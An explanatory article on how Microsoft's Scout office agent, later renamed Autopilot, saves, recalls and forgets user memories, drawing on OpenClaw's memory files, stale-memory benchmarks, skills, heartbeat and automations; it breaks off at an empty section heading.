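# Memory and personalization in Microsoft's Scout agent, now called Autopilot

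## What Scout is and how it became Autopilot

Microsoft Scout is a software agent for office work. An agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions as well as write text, such as reading a calendar, booking a meeting, sending an email or editing a file. Microsoft announced Scout on 2 June 2026 at Build, its annual developer conference. The company renamed it Autopilot on 25 September and began rolling it out on 17 November to customers in Frontier, its early-access program. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, Scout keeps working when nobody is typing to it, and it saves information about its user for later conversations.

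In its announcement, Microsoft described Scout as an agent that works across Teams (chat and meetings), Outlook (email and calendar), OneDrive (a person's own files) and SharePoint (shared files and sites), all part of its Microsoft 365 subscription for offices. The examples were mostly coordination chores, such as arranging a meeting across time zones, preparing the material for it, blocking out calendar time before a deadline, or pointing out a stalled decision. Scout would do this without needing a prompt each time, using Work IQ, Microsoft's service that interprets an organization's email, meetings, chats and files.

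It would also act under its own identity. Each agent has an account in Entra, the directory where Microsoft's business customers keep their user accounts, so an organization can trace an action to a particular agent.

### Lobster and Clawpilot

Scout came from two projects by Microsoft employees, and both projects grew out of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for always-on personal agents. Demonstrations of OpenClaw seemed widespread in early 2026. Microsoft interviewed the two men together about their projects in Command Line, its publication for developers.

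Omar Shahine, a longtime Microsoft employee, used OpenClaw in his spare time to build a family assistant called Lobster. He gave it its own Apple ID and email address so that he could text it from any device, and it handled travel logistics and sent family reminders. He first split Lobster into three agents with different security settings and tools, and eight weeks in, he had nine. After he presented Lobster to the company's AI Accelerator group, Microsoft made him a corporate vice president in charge of bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365 and the cloud, an effort called Project Lobster.

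Meanwhile, Jakob Werner, a member of Microsoft's technical staff, was writing a desktop app. OpenClaw had inspired him too, but he wanted something that anyone at Microsoft could use securely at work. Colleagues knew the app as Clawpilot, and thousands of them downloaded it within a couple of weeks. Werner joined the small team that Shahine was starting to assemble, and their combined work became Scout.

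The dates of this early phase are slightly uncertain. Foley (2026), in *Build 2026*, wrote that the project had begun a couple of months earlier and that Microsoft had tested Scout internally since May. But Sutheesh, in *Microsoft Scout*, a user's guide last checked on 12 June, reports months of use under the name Clawpilot, so the desktop app is probably older than the May date suggests.

Most of the work of turning the hobby project into a product went into controlling the agent. Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft executive quoted in *A new OS for work* (Constantin, 2026), said that the autonomy and flexibility of a good long-running agent also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". Microsoft said on Command Line that it addresses this by treating the container in which the agent runs (a sealed-off software environment) as untrusted. The agent's identity, access tokens and rules all sit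 outside the container, under Microsoft's control, and every tool call and model request passes through a checkpoint. Microsoft also takes in OpenClaw's software packages only through a supply chain that it curates and signs.

### What Microsoft advertised in June, and what customers could install

At Build, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, introduced "Autopilots" as a category of agents, with Scout as the first member. TechRadar's *A new category of agents* quoted him calling them "enterprise-grade Claws" that run in the customer's tenant, the organization's separate area within Microsoft's cloud. Users would be able to choose an agent's name and way of speaking and fully control its context and memory.

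The software that customers could download that month was closer to Clawpilot. Microsoft said in the announcement that its employees had been using "an early Microsoft Scout desktop experience", which it was now extending to Frontier organizations and a few customers in private preview. The June documentation covers a program for Windows and macOS. In it, Microsoft contrasts Scout, which "runs locally on your desktop", with Copilot Chat, its cloud-based conversational assistant.

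Microsoft's announcement and its documentation describe Scout differently. In the announcement, Microsoft said people would talk to Scout in Teams and use the desktop app to give it access to the browser and to files on their own machine. In the documentation, people type into a chat window in the app itself. Microsoft also announced that every agent would have its own Entra identity, but its responsible-AI Q&A for the desktop app says that Scout uses the person's existing Microsoft 365 credentials and has the same permissions as their account. An email that the desktop app sends would therefore seem to go out on the employee's own authority, although Microsoft had presented separate identity as a defining feature of the category.

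Microsoft says that OpenClaw technology powers Scout, and there is no reason to doubt this for the product as a whole. For the desktop app, however, the component Microsoft names in its documentation is the GitHub Copilot SDK, a toolkit from the company's coding assistant. The app may connect to outside AI models through this SDK. It is unclear how much OpenClaw code the desktop app contains.

### From Scout to Autopilot

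On 25 September Microsoft announced a new version of its Copilot app with three main parts: Home, Code and Autopilot. Home combines chat with Cowork, an agent for delegated tasks. Code builds small applications from plain-language descriptions. Constantin identified Autopilot as the former Scout. In June, Microsoft had used the name Autopilot for a category, not a single product.

Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, called Autopilot "a renamed and revamped version of Scout". Autopilot runs in the cloud. Its user gives it a name, a role and a goal, and it can then watch channels, follow up on threads, run recurring work and return to a project later without a prompt. The blogger rquickenden (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot*, added that it has its own computer, identity, memory and workspace, and that colleagues can @mention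 it in Teams, Outlook and documents much as they would a person. He described the earlier Scout as AI running on a local machine. Autopilot is much nearer to the agent that Nadella advertised in June than to the app that customers had been installing since.

Microsoft planned a private preview of Autopilot for the end of September, according to an announcement by Jared Spataro, its chief marketing officer for AI at Work, reprinted in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026). The wider release came at Ignite, the company's autumn conference. Spataro (2026) wrote in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* on 17 November that Autopilot was beginning to roll out to Frontier customers that day. Home became generally available at the same event, but Autopilot remained in early access.

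In describing Autopilot, neither Millward nor rquickenden reported whether Microsoft will keep the desktop app that people have used since June, or whether the app's saved memories will move to the new agent. A transfer is technically plausible, since the app keeps its memories in the user's OneDrive, which is already in the cloud, but users have no firm reason to expect one.

The table sets the two versions side by side.

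| | Scout desktop app, as Microsoft documented it in June | Cloud agent, advertised in June as Scout and released as Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the user's own computer (Windows 11 or macOS 12 and later), with language-model requests going through GitHub Copilot | In Microsoft's cloud, with its own workspace |
| How the user reaches it | A chat window in the app; no mobile version | Teams and Outlook, where people can mention it like a colleague |
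| What it can access | A chosen folder of files, the command line, a web browser, and the user's email, calendar, Teams chats and OneDrive | Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint, according to the June announcement, within limits that the organization sets |
| Whose identity it uses | The user's own Microsoft 365 sign-in | Its own |
| License and billing | Frontier enrollment and a GitHub Copilot license, which also handles billing for AI credits | Frontier access; Microsoft bills by usage |

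### Who can get it, and what it costs

Neither version is open to everyone. For the June release, the organization had to enroll in Frontier, an administrator had to configure a policy in Intune (Microsoft's service for managing company devices), and someone had to sign an opt-in attestation. Employees with a GitHub Copilot license could then download the app. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, links the license requirement to the billing of AI credits, which went through GitHub Copilot. It gives no date for general availability.

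In June, Microsoft admitted only organizations with a Microsoft 365 Copilot license to Frontier, so a customer who wanted to try the desktop app needed two different Copilot products. By mid-November, Frontier access no longer required a Copilot license, according to Topedia Blog's *Frontier access now includes Microsoft Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint* (2026). Frontier members may still need to buy another license to run Autopilot, however, because Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists it among the headline features that require Frontier, an extra license, or both.

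Microsoft charges for Autopilot by usage. Its costs are less predictable than a chatbot's because it works unprompted and can presumably run up charges while its user is away. Millward interviewed Chris Regan, managing partner of a firm that sells and manages Microsoft products, who sets spending quotas for clients that use AI agents. Regan said that some of their employees reach the quota a week into the month and ask for more. He was talking about agents in general, before Autopilot's wider release. Millward's article also listed the services that Microsoft's cost-management tools then covered, including Cowork, Code and Work IQ. Autopilot was not on the list, but Microsoft said that more services would follow.

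### Why an agent needs a memory of its own

A language model does not retain anything from one conversation to the next. Training sets its parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds to text, and ordinary use does not change them. Each time the model runs, it takes text as input and produces more text as output, but stores neither. Even within a single chat, the surrounding software supplies the earlier messages again with each new one.

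Suppose a manager tells her agent on Monday that she takes no meetings before ten. On Thursday, in a new conversation, she asks it to find time with a supplier. Monday's remark isn't in the model's input, so the model may well propose 8:30. To prevent this, the agent's software has to save a line such as "no meetings before 10:00" on Monday and add it to the model's input with Thursday's request. In Scout, a memory is a saved record of this kind, containing a preference, a decision or a piece of context. Microsoft distinguishes memories from the session history, the log of past conversations, which the desktop app can also search.

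An agent that works in the background needs memory more than a chatbot does, because the user may not be there to repeat a forgotten instruction. The Scout desktop app, for example, has a mode that Microsoft calls heartbeat, in which it runs a set prompt every 15 to 120 minutes while the user is away.

Shahine compared the mechanism to a diary, telling Microsoft's Command Line that agents such as OpenClaw are "writing things down just like people do". Like diary entries, memories stored this way can go out of date. A year after Shahine told ChatGPT that his daughter was 17 and his son 13, it still had them at those ages.

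A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a few years of office email will exceed that limit many times over. The software must therefore choose which records to supply for each request. If it leaves out a relevant fact that the agent has saved, the agent may act as if it had never saved that fact.

A user's memories change the text that Scout's model receives, and nothing in Microsoft's technical documentation suggests that they change the model itself. Microsoft's June announcement wrote of Scout "learning how you work", which could give the impression that the model changes, but Microsoft states in the documentation that Scout "doesn't use your data to train AI models" and that the app stores memories in the user's OneDrive. Users can also open a list of their memories and delete individual entries, which is easy with separate records but would be very hard if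 training had worked the memories into a model's parameters.

The desktop app sends its language-model requests, including any memory it adds to them, through GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft says operates under separate terms. Microsoft also uses the ratings and comments that people choose to submit, which are separate from their stored memories, to improve Scout's quality and safety. These statements all concern the desktop app. Millward reported that Autopilot has its own memory but did not describe how that memory works.

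## How Scout saves, recalls and forgets

Microsoft's guide to the Scout desktop app covers memory in a few short paragraphs. They describe what a user will notice but leave out most of how memory works. They apply only to the desktop app, and Autopilot's memory may work differently.

### One preference, from Monday to Thursday

Suppose the manager from the earlier example has no meetings before ten because she drives her son to school. On Monday she asks Scout to arrange a call. Scout proposes 8:30, and she types that she never meets anyone before ten because of the school run.

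She doesn't have to ask the app to remember this. Microsoft says that Scout "proactively saves important information as you work", but doesn't define "important" or say whether the app saves during the conversation or afterwards, or whether it notifies the user. A language model presumably selects what to save, since a fixed rule could hardly distinguish a standing preference from a complaint about one bad morning. But a model can also confuse the two. If she had typed only that 8:30 was too early, the app might have saved a general rule she didn't intend.

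It is hard to say how much the app saves in practice. Sutheesh, who published pictures of his settings in June, had six memories after months of use. This suggests that the app saves sparingly, but he may have deleted some memories, and he is only one user. Each memory had a category label, and the labels he mentions are context, fact, decision and preference.

Microsoft says memories persist across sessions, so Monday's memory is "available" on Thursday when the manager opens a new conversation and asks Scout to find time with a supplier. Each memory has a provenance label, which would mark this one as inferred in a session. Microsoft doesn't explain how the app selects memories and puts them into the model's input, which is the largest gap in the documentation.

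The app could add every memory to every request. Sutheesh found a setting that capped the number of memories at 200 in his copy. At 30 words each, 200 memories come to 6,000 words, or very roughly 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The default model in his copy, Claude Opus 4.7, accepted a million tokens, so all 200 memories would take up less than 1 percent of that. Those tokens would add to the cost of each request, but the app would never miss a memory because of a bad search.

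Alternatively, the app could search for memories that seem relevant. Sutheesh's account suggests that it does. He writes that the category labels help Scout retrieve a preference without unrelated facts, and that "semantic retrieval", or search by meaning, is the memory feature he uses most. But he typically asks what he told Scout about some topic last week, and the app might answer that from session history. If the app does search memories, a keyword search would miss "no meetings before 10:00" when the user asks Scout to "find time with the supplier", because the two have no words in common. A search by meaning would probably find it.

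The model may not act on a memory even when the memory is in its input. Microsoft's list of the checks Scout makes automatically when it schedules a meeting includes attendees' availability and out-of-office blocks, but not saved preferences. Blocking out early mornings in her calendar would probably be more dependable for the manager, since the availability check should catch them.

It is also unclear whether memories reach the parts of Scout that work in the background. Besides heartbeat, Scout can launch sub-agents for large jobs, helper agents that work separately, each with its own instructions. If a sub-agent receives only those instructions, the main agent has to include the ten o'clock rule in them, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it does.

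| Step | What Microsoft documents | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The user states a preference | She types it in the app's chat window | |
| The app saves it | Scout saves "important information" without a request | What counts as important, when the app saves, and whether it notifies the user |
| The memory persists | It lasts across sessions, and the user can view or delete it | Whether it expires, and whether a newer memory replaces it |
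| A later conversation receives it | Memories are available in future conversations | How the app selects them, and whether heartbeat and sub-agents receive them |
| The agent acts on it | Scout "remembers" preferences, decisions and context | How much weight a memory has against other instructions and data |

If Scout proposes 8:30 again on Thursday, the manager can open her list of memories. If the rule is missing, the app never saved it or has since removed it. If the rule is there, either the app didn't recall it or the model didn't follow it, and the list doesn't show which.

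### Saved memories and session history

Microsoft lists "Memory and session history" as a single feature, but Scout uses the two for different kinds of questions. It uses saved memory to answer a question like "What time of day do I prefer meetings?" To answer "What did I work on last week?", one of Microsoft's own examples for history, Scout has to go back through the week's sessions, because no single preference or decision contains the answer. In Microsoft's other examples, a user asks how she handled authentication in an earlier project, or asks Scout to find the session in which she set up a software build pipeline.

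Saved memory and the conversation log sometimes overlap, and the log then has more detail. The manager's saved memory may contain only the rule, while Monday's conversation also includes the reason for it, the school run. Someone checking whether the rule still applies needs that reason.

In the app, Sutheesh's settings page also has separate sections for memories and for automatically deleting old sessions. Automatic deletion is off by default, so deleting the ten o'clock memory would presumably leave Monday's conversation in the log, where a search could find the remark again. Microsoft doesn't say whether the app ever creates new memories from old sessions.

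A very long conversation can outgrow the model's input. Software commonly handles this through compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Smith (2026), in *Enhancements to Microsoft Scout Increase AI Model, Chat Navigation Flexibility*, reports that a July release of the desktop app let users compact a session by hand. If the manager mentions her rule early in a long session and the summary omits it, the model will no longer have the rule unless the app has already saved it as a memory. Smith's list of new features doesn't include any change in how Scout chooses or recalls memories.

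### OpenClaw's memory files

OpenClaw's developers document their memory system in much more detail. In the November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, they write that "there is no hidden state": the agent writes plain text files in a folder on the user's machine, and what isn't in the files is lost to later sessions. The files use Markdown, a simple format that people can read and edit. There are four kinds:

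- `USER.md` contains stable preferences and facts about the user, written as instructions. The software loads it at the start of each session.
- `MEMORY.md` contains lasting facts and decisions that aren't about the user's profile. It also loads at the start.
- Daily notes, one or more files per date, contain observations and summaries. When the user starts a fresh session, the notes from today and yesterday load automatically, and the agent can search the rest.
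- `DREAMS.md` is a log for people to review, which records how the software has moved material from the daily notes into long-term memory.

In OpenClaw, the manager's rule would belong in `USER.md`, perhaps as "Schedule no meetings before 10:00". That line would already be in the model's input when Thursday's session opened, so the agent wouldn't need to search for it. The school run might appear only in Monday's daily note. By Thursday that note would no longer load automatically, so the agent would have to look for it with a search tool that matches by both meaning and keywords.

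If `MEMORY.md` grows too long, OpenClaw keeps the whole file on disk but gives the model a truncated copy. A user could therefore see a fact in the file and still get an answer that ignores it. To help prevent losses in long conversations, OpenClaw silently reminds the agent to save anything important to the day's note before it compacts a session.

OpenClaw's developers also advise that when a preference changes, the agent should replace the old line in `USER.md` so that the file doesn't contain contradictory instructions. For notes that affect what the agent may do, they recommend recording the conditions under which the note applies and when it expires. For example, "No meetings before ten while the school run lasts" would be a better note than "No meetings before ten."

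Neither Microsoft nor Sutheesh reports that Scout stores its memories this way, and the limited evidence points to a different system in the desktop app. Sutheesh says the app's memory store is called `m-memory.json`. JSON is a format for structured data, and the category labels and numerical cap also fit a list of separate records better than a few pages of notes. He doesn't show the file's contents, so this is suggestive at most. Scout's skills, by contrast, are Markdown files, much like OpenClaw's.

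The cloud agent may use more of OpenClaw's code, but that wouldn't show that it keeps OpenClaw's memory files. Those files have also changed since Scout's launch. The July version of OpenClaw's *Memory overview* described three kinds of memory file, with no `USER.md` and with preferences stored in `MEMORY.md`. If Microsoft did adopt OpenClaw's memory, the current documentation may not describe the version it adopted.

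### Forgetting what goes unused

Werner, who wrote the desktop app, told Microsoft's Command Line that he thought about human memory when he designed the system. He forgets things he doesn't use, and he wanted the software to do the same rather than keep "an infinite diary of things". He described layers of memory, with items becoming more relevant through regular use and disappearing over time if nobody uses them.

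He said nothing more about the mechanism, including how many layers there are or how fast memories fade. "Disappears" could mean that the software deletes a memory or only ranks it lower. Most importantly, he didn't define "use". The app might count a use whenever it puts a memory into the model's input, or only when the memory changes what the agent does.

The idea has precedents. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemoryBank, a 2024 research system based on the forgetting curves that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885. MemoryBank reinforces important memories that it accesses often and lets neglected ones fade.

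OpenClaw has a related background process, called dreaming, that decides which daily notes to add to long-term memory. In the April 2026 version, it scored each note on four signals. How often searches had returned the note and how relevant it had been each counted for 35 percent. The variety of queries that had returned it and its recency each counted for 15 percent, with recency losing half its value every 14 days. Dreaming was still optional and off by default in June, according to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, and by November it was on by default. Like Werner's layers, it promotes notes that get used, but it mainly adds notes to long-term memory, whereas Werner also wanted unused items to drop out.

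The released desktop app may not work as Werner described. Microsoft's guide doesn't mention fading, and it advises users to review their memories and delete those that are no longer relevant, which would be less necessary if the app did this well by itself. Sutheesh writes that once the number of memories reaches the cap, older ones "age out". If he means this literally, the app drops memories by age. The manager's ten o'clock rule might be one of the oldest memories and also the one Scout uses most, in which case a strict age rule would delete it among the first, while Werner's design would keep it. Sutheesh had only six memories out of a possible 200, so he hadn't seen what happens at the cap.

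ChatGPT still listed Shahine's children as 17 and 13 a year after recording their ages. Shahine said the system had no concept that some facts change with time while others, such as a person's name, don't. Letting unused memories fade wouldn't have helped much, because a parent who often asks for help with family plans would keep using the outdated ages, making them among the strongest memories in the store. It would be better to store the children's dates of birth, or at least the date on which Shahine gave their ages, so that the model could work out their current ages.

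### A worked example of fading

A small calculation shows what use-based forgetting can and can't do. The rule and numbers are only illustrative, and Microsoft hasn't published its actual algorithm.

Suppose each memory has a strength. Every use adds 1, and the strength halves every 30 days. If the uses fell on days t₁, t₂ and so on, the strength on day t is the sum of what remains of each:

S(t) = 2^(−(t − t₁)/30) + 2^(−(t − t₂)/30) + …

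A memory that Scout uses once starts at 1. It falls to 0.5 after 30 days, 0.25 after 60 and 0.125 after 90.

A memory used once a week keeps about 85 percent of its strength between uses, since 2^(−7/30) is roughly 0.851. Each use adds 1, so the strength stops growing when the weekly loss is also 1. At that point, the strength just after a use, S, satisfies S = 1 + 0.851 × S, which gives about 6.7. The same calculation works for other intervals.

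| Time between uses | Strength just after a use | Strength just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 30 days | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 days | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| 365 days | 1.0 | 0.0002 |

If the app deleted any memory whose strength fell below 0.2, it would forget the hotel that the manager chose for a single trip after about 70 days, as Werner wanted. But it would also forget the name of the colleague who must approve the quarterly figures, about three weeks before she next needs it. Facts needed only once a year would also be deleted before their next use. Lowering the threshold or slowing the decay would save some of these memories but also keep more clutter. A designer could also exempt certain categories from fading. The labels that Sutheesh saw would make that possible, though he doesn't report that Scout does it.

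False memories that stay in use are a harder problem. In September the manager's son starts taking the bus, and she mentions to Scout that she is now free from nine. The app saves this as a new memory with a strength of 1. The old rule, which Scout has used every week, has a strength of about 6.7. If the app ranks memories by strength, the old rule comes first and Scout schedules by it, which adds another 1 to its strength.

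Even if Scout stops using the old rule as soon as it is corrected and uses the new memory every week, the new memory overtakes the old one only at its fifth use, about a month later. If nothing else removes the old rule, it falls below the threshold only after about five months without use.

The manager might not notice this, because Scout would keep offering her workable times after ten and she would never see the nine o'clock slots it had skipped.

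How quickly a false memory becomes entrenched depends on what the software counts as a use. In the April version of dreaming, OpenClaw recorded every search hit, whether or not the note was correct, so notes that came up often gained strength even if they were wrong. Counting only uses the user had confirmed would be safer, but people seldom confirm anything when, say, a meeting goes ahead without trouble. By a later version, OpenClaw had added a separate step in which a model compares candidate memories with the existing `MEMORY.md` and chooses whether to add an entry, merge it with another or replace an old one. This step can correct a false memory directly, provided the model recognizes that the new fact contradicts it.

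### How well agents update old memories

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that agents often fail to recognize this. Neither tested Scout.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines changes that users imply but don't state. In one example, a user says he cycles to work every day, and months later says he has broken his leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but an assistant should infer this before planning his commute. The same problem arises if the manager tells Scout only that her son now takes the bus.

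The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios with the help of a language model, and human experts checked and edited them. The researchers placed the old and new remarks in separate conversations, within a history of up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated chat. They asked three kinds of question about each scenario, 1,200 in all. For the cyclist, the first was a direct question about whether he still commutes by bike. The second was a request worded as if the old fact were still true, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day. The third was an ordinary request that mentioned neither remark, such as one for a commute plan for the week.

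The best model tested gave a satisfactory response to 55.2 percent of the questions. When a question contained an outdated assumption, models often accepted it. They often failed to act on the new information even when they had retrieved it, so better search alone wouldn't solve the problem. A language model graded the responses, and its grades agreed with human ones 95.8 percent of the time.

The 55.2 percent figure is a reason for caution about Scout, but it doesn't estimate how Scout would perform. Chao and colleagues designed their scenarios to be difficult. They tested models available by May 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and memory systems such as Mem0 and Zep. Their list of models does not include Claude Opus 4.7, the default in Sutheesh's copy of Scout, and newer models may do better.

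*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) sets a task that looks easier, because the new fact is explicit and the memory system has stored both versions. The benchmark has 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Murshed gave the facts to memory systems in date order and then asked for the current value. The reported results use 468 of the facts.

A standard search by similarity of meaning put an outdated version first for 53 percent of the questions. This happens because statements like "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" match a question about Sagan's team roughly equally well, so their order is close to chance.

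Sorting the top two results by date put the current fact first 92.5 percent of the time, but the outdated statement usually remained among the results. Murshed had two language models answer from the results, and one did worse with the re-sorted results than with the original ones.

Overwriting the old fact avoids this, because the model then receives only one version. But it is hard to tell when two statements concern the same fact. One method, which looked for the person's full name, put the current fact first for 97.2 percent of the questions when every statement repeated the name. When later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone, the figure fell to 16.9 percent. A method that matched short forms to full names by their spelling reached 71.4 percent. People rarely repeat full names when they chat with an assistant, so the lower figures are probably closer to ordinary use.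 The manager's two remarks would be harder still to connect, because a rule about meeting times and a comment about a school bus share no name.

Murshed tested three existing memory products, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, and each handled replacement differently, which is a reason not to guess Scout's behavior from theirs.

Old memories can also have a weaker influence that a right-or-wrong test would miss. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases in which an agent recognized the newer memory but the older one still affected its answer. For example, the manager's agent might accept that she is free from nine but still tend to suggest late-morning slots.

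Microsoft hasn't published comparable results for Scout. It says it evaluates the desktop app on task completion, response quality, user feedback, and safety and compliance. None of these areas is specific to memory, though an outdated memory could lower the response quality score or earn a thumbs-down from a user who notices it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) proposes a dedicated memory score that rewards an agent for using valid memories and penalizes it for using obsolete ones.

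## How Scout adapts to a person's work

Saved memories are only part of how Scout adapts to its user. The desktop app also searches the user's email and files, follows instructions they have written, runs on schedules they have set, and skips approvals they have waived. Two people could therefore have quite different agents a month after installing the app, even if neither had any saved memories.

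Suppose the manager from the earlier examples asks Scout to write her director a status report on her team's projects. She has never asked for one before, so Scout has no memory of how she likes these reports written.

### What Work IQ contributes

Scout can still write a reasonable first draft, because most of the material is in her Microsoft 365 account. For simple jobs, such as listing unread email, the desktop app searches the mailbox directly. Microsoft says that for questions that span several services, Scout uses Work IQ, which searches email, calendar, Teams and documents and combines what it finds. One of Microsoft's examples is a request to find everything related to a planning initiative, and a status report is a similar task.

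According to *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026), the service reads the content of files and messages, as well as metadata about how people act and communicate over time. An organization can also connect other business systems. From this data, Work IQ infers what skills people have, which projects are important, whom they work with and for, and how often they collaborate. It finds content through an index that matches by meaning, which narrows a tenant's files and messages to a limited set of candidates. Spataro argued at Ignite that access to the data isn't enough, and that the hard part is identifying what matters for the task.

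The manager would mainly notice that she has fewer questions to answer. She doesn't have to list her projects or say who works on them. Sutheesh gives the example of "the Q3 deck", a phrase that refers to a specific file at a given company.

Patton doesn't say how Work IQ weighs its signals. If it relies heavily on the volume of communication, a project with sixty emails this week would look more important than one with three. That ranking is often right, but a project can go quiet because it is stuck, and the director would want to know about that one first.

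The app writes memories in advance, but Work IQ searches emails and files when a question comes in, so Work IQ's answers can change when those sources change. If a new colleague takes over approval of the quarterly figures in September, a memory naming the old approver would still name him in October. A Work IQ search might find the email announcing the change, but it might also find an older email that names the old approver.

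The manager also corrects the two differently. She can delete a wrong memory from her list. But if Work IQ has drawn on an outdated planning document, there is no entry on the list to delete, so she has to fix the document or tell Scout that it is out of date.

Access also differs from person to person. According to Microsoft's *Work IQ overview*, every request runs on behalf of a specific user and reaches only what that user has permission to see. The director could therefore type the same request and get a different report.

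Microsoft's use of the name has made the distinction harder to follow. Patton described a separate memory for Copilot, which combines what users ask it to remember with what it infers from their chat history. Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over* (2026) presents memory as part of Work IQ. In November Microsoft (2026) also began giving Frontier customers a Work IQ feature that saves preferences and recurring instructions in Copilot Workspaces, its shared project areas. These are Copilot features, and Microsoft hasn't linked them to the Scout desktop app's list of memories, so users will probably have to tell Scout their preferences even if they have already told Copilot.

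### Personality, name and goal

The desktop app has several personalities that change its conversational style. The default is "helpful and professional", and users can choose another during setup. The chosen personality stays on in new chats until the user changes it. Sutheesh found seven personalities in his copy, including a sarcastic teenager, a nature-documentary narrator and Marvin, the depressed robot from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. He tried one with dry humor and went back to the default the same day.

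TestingCatalog, which took an early look at the app, also considered personality a minor feature and the automations more substantial. Users can't add their own personalities, so a team that wants the agent to follow its house style has to put that style in a skill.

At Build, Nadella promised that users could name their agents. Microsoft's setup guide for the desktop app has no step for naming the agent or setting a goal, but Autopilot added both. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), users pick the agent's look, name it and choose from suggested goals. Autopilot then maps their commitments, collaborators and work patterns, proposes a plan, and starts work once they approve it.

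The goal matters far more than the name because it determines what the agent works on when nobody is instructing it. Microsoft's examples include keeping a procurement process on track and sending a daily status email about a product launch. The manager could make her weekly report a goal. In the desktop app, she has to build the equivalent herself from a skill and an automation.

### Feedback

Scout's first report runs to two pages and leaves the blocked projects until the end. The manager asks for one page with the blocked projects first. Scout revises the draft and may also save the preference. If it does, next Friday's draft should be closer to what she wants.

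A rating probably wouldn't have the same effect as a typed correction. Microsoft collects ratings to improve the product in general and doesn't describe any way for a thumbs-down to change one user's agent. A typed correction is therefore more useful to the manager, and a specific one is better than "this isn't right" because it gives the app something definite to save.

When Scout needs more information, it asks a question with a set of choices, and the user can pick one or skip the question. Microsoft doesn't say whether Scout remembers these responses, or whether it learns when a user refuses to let it take an action.

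### Skills

By the third Friday, the manager is tired of hoping that the app has saved the right things. She can write the procedure down as a skill, which is a folder containing a file named `SKILL.md`. Microsoft's own sample skill is a weekly report too. Hers might look like this:

```
---
description: "Writes my Friday status report for the director."
---
Go through this week's email, meetings and project files.
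Put blocked projects first, then decisions, then next steps.
Keep it to one page and save it as a Word document.
```

The frontmatter, between the rows of hyphens, is a short block of labelled settings, which here contains only a description. The instructions below it are in ordinary language. Microsoft says the app looks for custom skills at the start of each conversation, so she may need to open a new one before hers works. She doesn't have to name the skill, because the app selects skills to load based on what the task needs. It presumably selects them by their descriptions, in which case "Writes my Friday status report" will work better than "Reports".

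Skills come in three tiers, which differ in where they are available:

| Tier | Folder | Where it works | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled | `~/.copilot/bundled-skills/` | Every installation | Microsoft, through app updates; users can only switch one off |
| Workspace | `~/.copilot/m-skills/` | All of the user's devices, through cloud sync | The user |
| Global user | `~/.copilot/skills/` | One machine, in every conversation | The user |

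The names are confusing because a "global" skill stays on one computer, while a "workspace" skill is available on all of the user's computers. Microsoft's instructions for creating a skill use the global folder. If the manager follows them and later gets a new laptop, her report skill won't be on it unless she copies the folder.

Microsoft documents five bundled skills: Word, Excel, PowerPoint, the shared-document tool Loop, and a builder for interactive web pages. The blog draft notes Field Journal, where Sutheesh published his guide, reports two more in the installed app. One works with the drawing tool Excalidraw, and the other prepares expense reports and can match American Express charges.

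A skill is more dependable than a memory for a procedure like this one, because the manager chose its exact wording and the file won't fade or drop off a list of 200, as a memory can. But Microsoft doesn't validate custom skills and tells users to review the results carefully. A skill can also conflict with a memory. If she tells Scout in August that the director now wants two pages, the app might save that as a memory while the skill still says one. Microsoft doesn't say which the model should follow, so it would be safer for her to edit the file.

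### Heartbeat and automations

The manager still has to ask for the report every Friday, but the desktop app has two ways to run a prompt without her asking.

Heartbeat repeats a single prompt that the user writes. The user chooses an interval of 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour or two hours, and the days and hours when Heartbeat is active, such as Monday to Friday from 9 AM to 6 PM. On that schedule, a 15-minute interval means about 180 runs a week, and a two-hour interval about 22. Each run presumably uses AI credits, so a short interval makes most sense for urgent matters. Sutheesh suggests 15 minutes for someone on call who needs to hear about incidents.

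His own heartbeat prompt, "check all my standups", had Scout look through his team's stand-up channels for anything he needed to act on. He set it to run every 30 minutes and switched it on only during busy periods. He writes that when a run finds nothing, it finishes silently.

Heartbeat also seems the most likely way to get some of the proactive help that Microsoft advertised. On Command Line, Microsoft described an agent that notices an overbooked calendar and proposes changes before the week begins. The desktop app could do that if the user wrote a heartbeat prompt asking for it.

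Heartbeat would run far too often for a weekly report. An automation is a better fit because each one has its own name, prompt and trigger. The trigger can be a schedule or a condition. If it is a condition, the user states what to check and how often. An automation can also run once and then switch itself off. The manager might set one for Fridays at 3 PM with the prompt "Write my status report and save the draft". She could add another that checks on Thursdays whether every project lead has sent an update.

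Sutheesh had four automations in June. One checked his inbox for customer requests five times a day, and another looked through all his code repositories on Monday mornings. The other two were a daily check on system alerts and a weekday project briefing. He writes that most people end up with more automations than they expected, though he gives no figures.

The manager should put the format in the skill rather than rely on memory, since saved memories may not reach background runs. She should also keep her laptop awake. According to Sutheesh, heartbeats run only while the device is awake, and the same is probably true of automations, since the app that runs them is on the same machine. Autopilot is a cloud agent, so it doesn't need her laptop to be awake.

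### How "Always allow" widens what the agent does

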